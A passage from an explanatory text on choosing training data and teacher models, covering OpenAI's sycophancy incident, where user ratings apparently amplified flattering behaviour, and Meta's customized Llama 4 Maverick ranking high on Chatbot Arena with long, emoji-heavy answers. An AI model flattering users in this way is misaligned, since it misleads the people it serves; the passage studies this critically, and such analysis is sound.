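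The case is weaker evidence about how much harm the ratings did, because OpenAI changed several things at once and said only that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the ratings would have shown how much harm they did, provided that the comparison included a test of sycophancy.

OpenAI's choice to go ahead despite the testers' doubts is a matter of release policy. Better data selection might have prevented the problem, but OpenAI could also have caught it by treating those doubts as a reason to wait. The Olmo 3 team's informal "vibe tests" can also help catch such problems, as long as the team lets a bad impression override a good average score.

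### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

The other incident began when Meta released its Llama 4 models. An experimental version of one of them, Maverick, ranked second on the voting site Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version people could download was a different model, which ranked below several older models when the Arena tested it.

The Arena's operators published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental model. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the model's answers were longer and more engaging than the public version's, and used many emojis. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had labelled the model experimental, but many users assumed it was the one they could download.

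Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticized the Arena more broadly in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. According to a press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, they counted as many as 27 Meta models in private testing in one month before the Llama 4 release. The Arena didn't require companies to publish the results of every model they tested, so a company could try many versions and reveal only the best.

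This is another example of the winner's curse. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the top-rated one would be overrated by about 20 points. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means voters prefer a model's answers about 53% of the time. Such luck could therefore affect the order of closely ranked models but couldn't lift a mediocre one to second place. Its effect would also shrink as more votes came in. Private testing gives a company a more lasting advantage if the versions differ in style, because the company can then learn what voters like and build more of it into the next version.

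The Arena's operators replied that they had helped Meta with testing before the release, as they had many other companies. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they defended their aim of providing truthful, scientific evaluation, thanked the critics, and said they planned improvements because of the discussions. Private testing has a legitimate use, since it lets a company learn from real users before it releases a model. The more serious objection is to publishing only the best result, and helping every company in the same way doesn't answer it.

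This dispute is mostly about disclosure. Neither the published votes nor the complaints about private testing reveal what data Meta used to make the experimental model more appealing, so the incident can't show which datasets raise an Arena rating. It does show that a developer can produce a version that voters rank far higher than the one it releases. A developer who kept whichever dataset raised the Arena rating most could easily end up with a model that gives longer answers and uses more emojis, much as DPO on pairs from Gemma and Mistral made student models use more emojis.

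The incident also matters to anyone choosing a teacher model by its rank. In April 2025, a developer who saw Maverick in second place and downloaded it to generate training data would have been using a model that hadn't earned that rank. LMArena now says in its policy, last updated in September 2025, that the leaderboard lists only generally available models. For scores that companies publish themselves, a developer still has to check that the company tested the same version, with the same settings and instructions, that the developer will use to generate training data.
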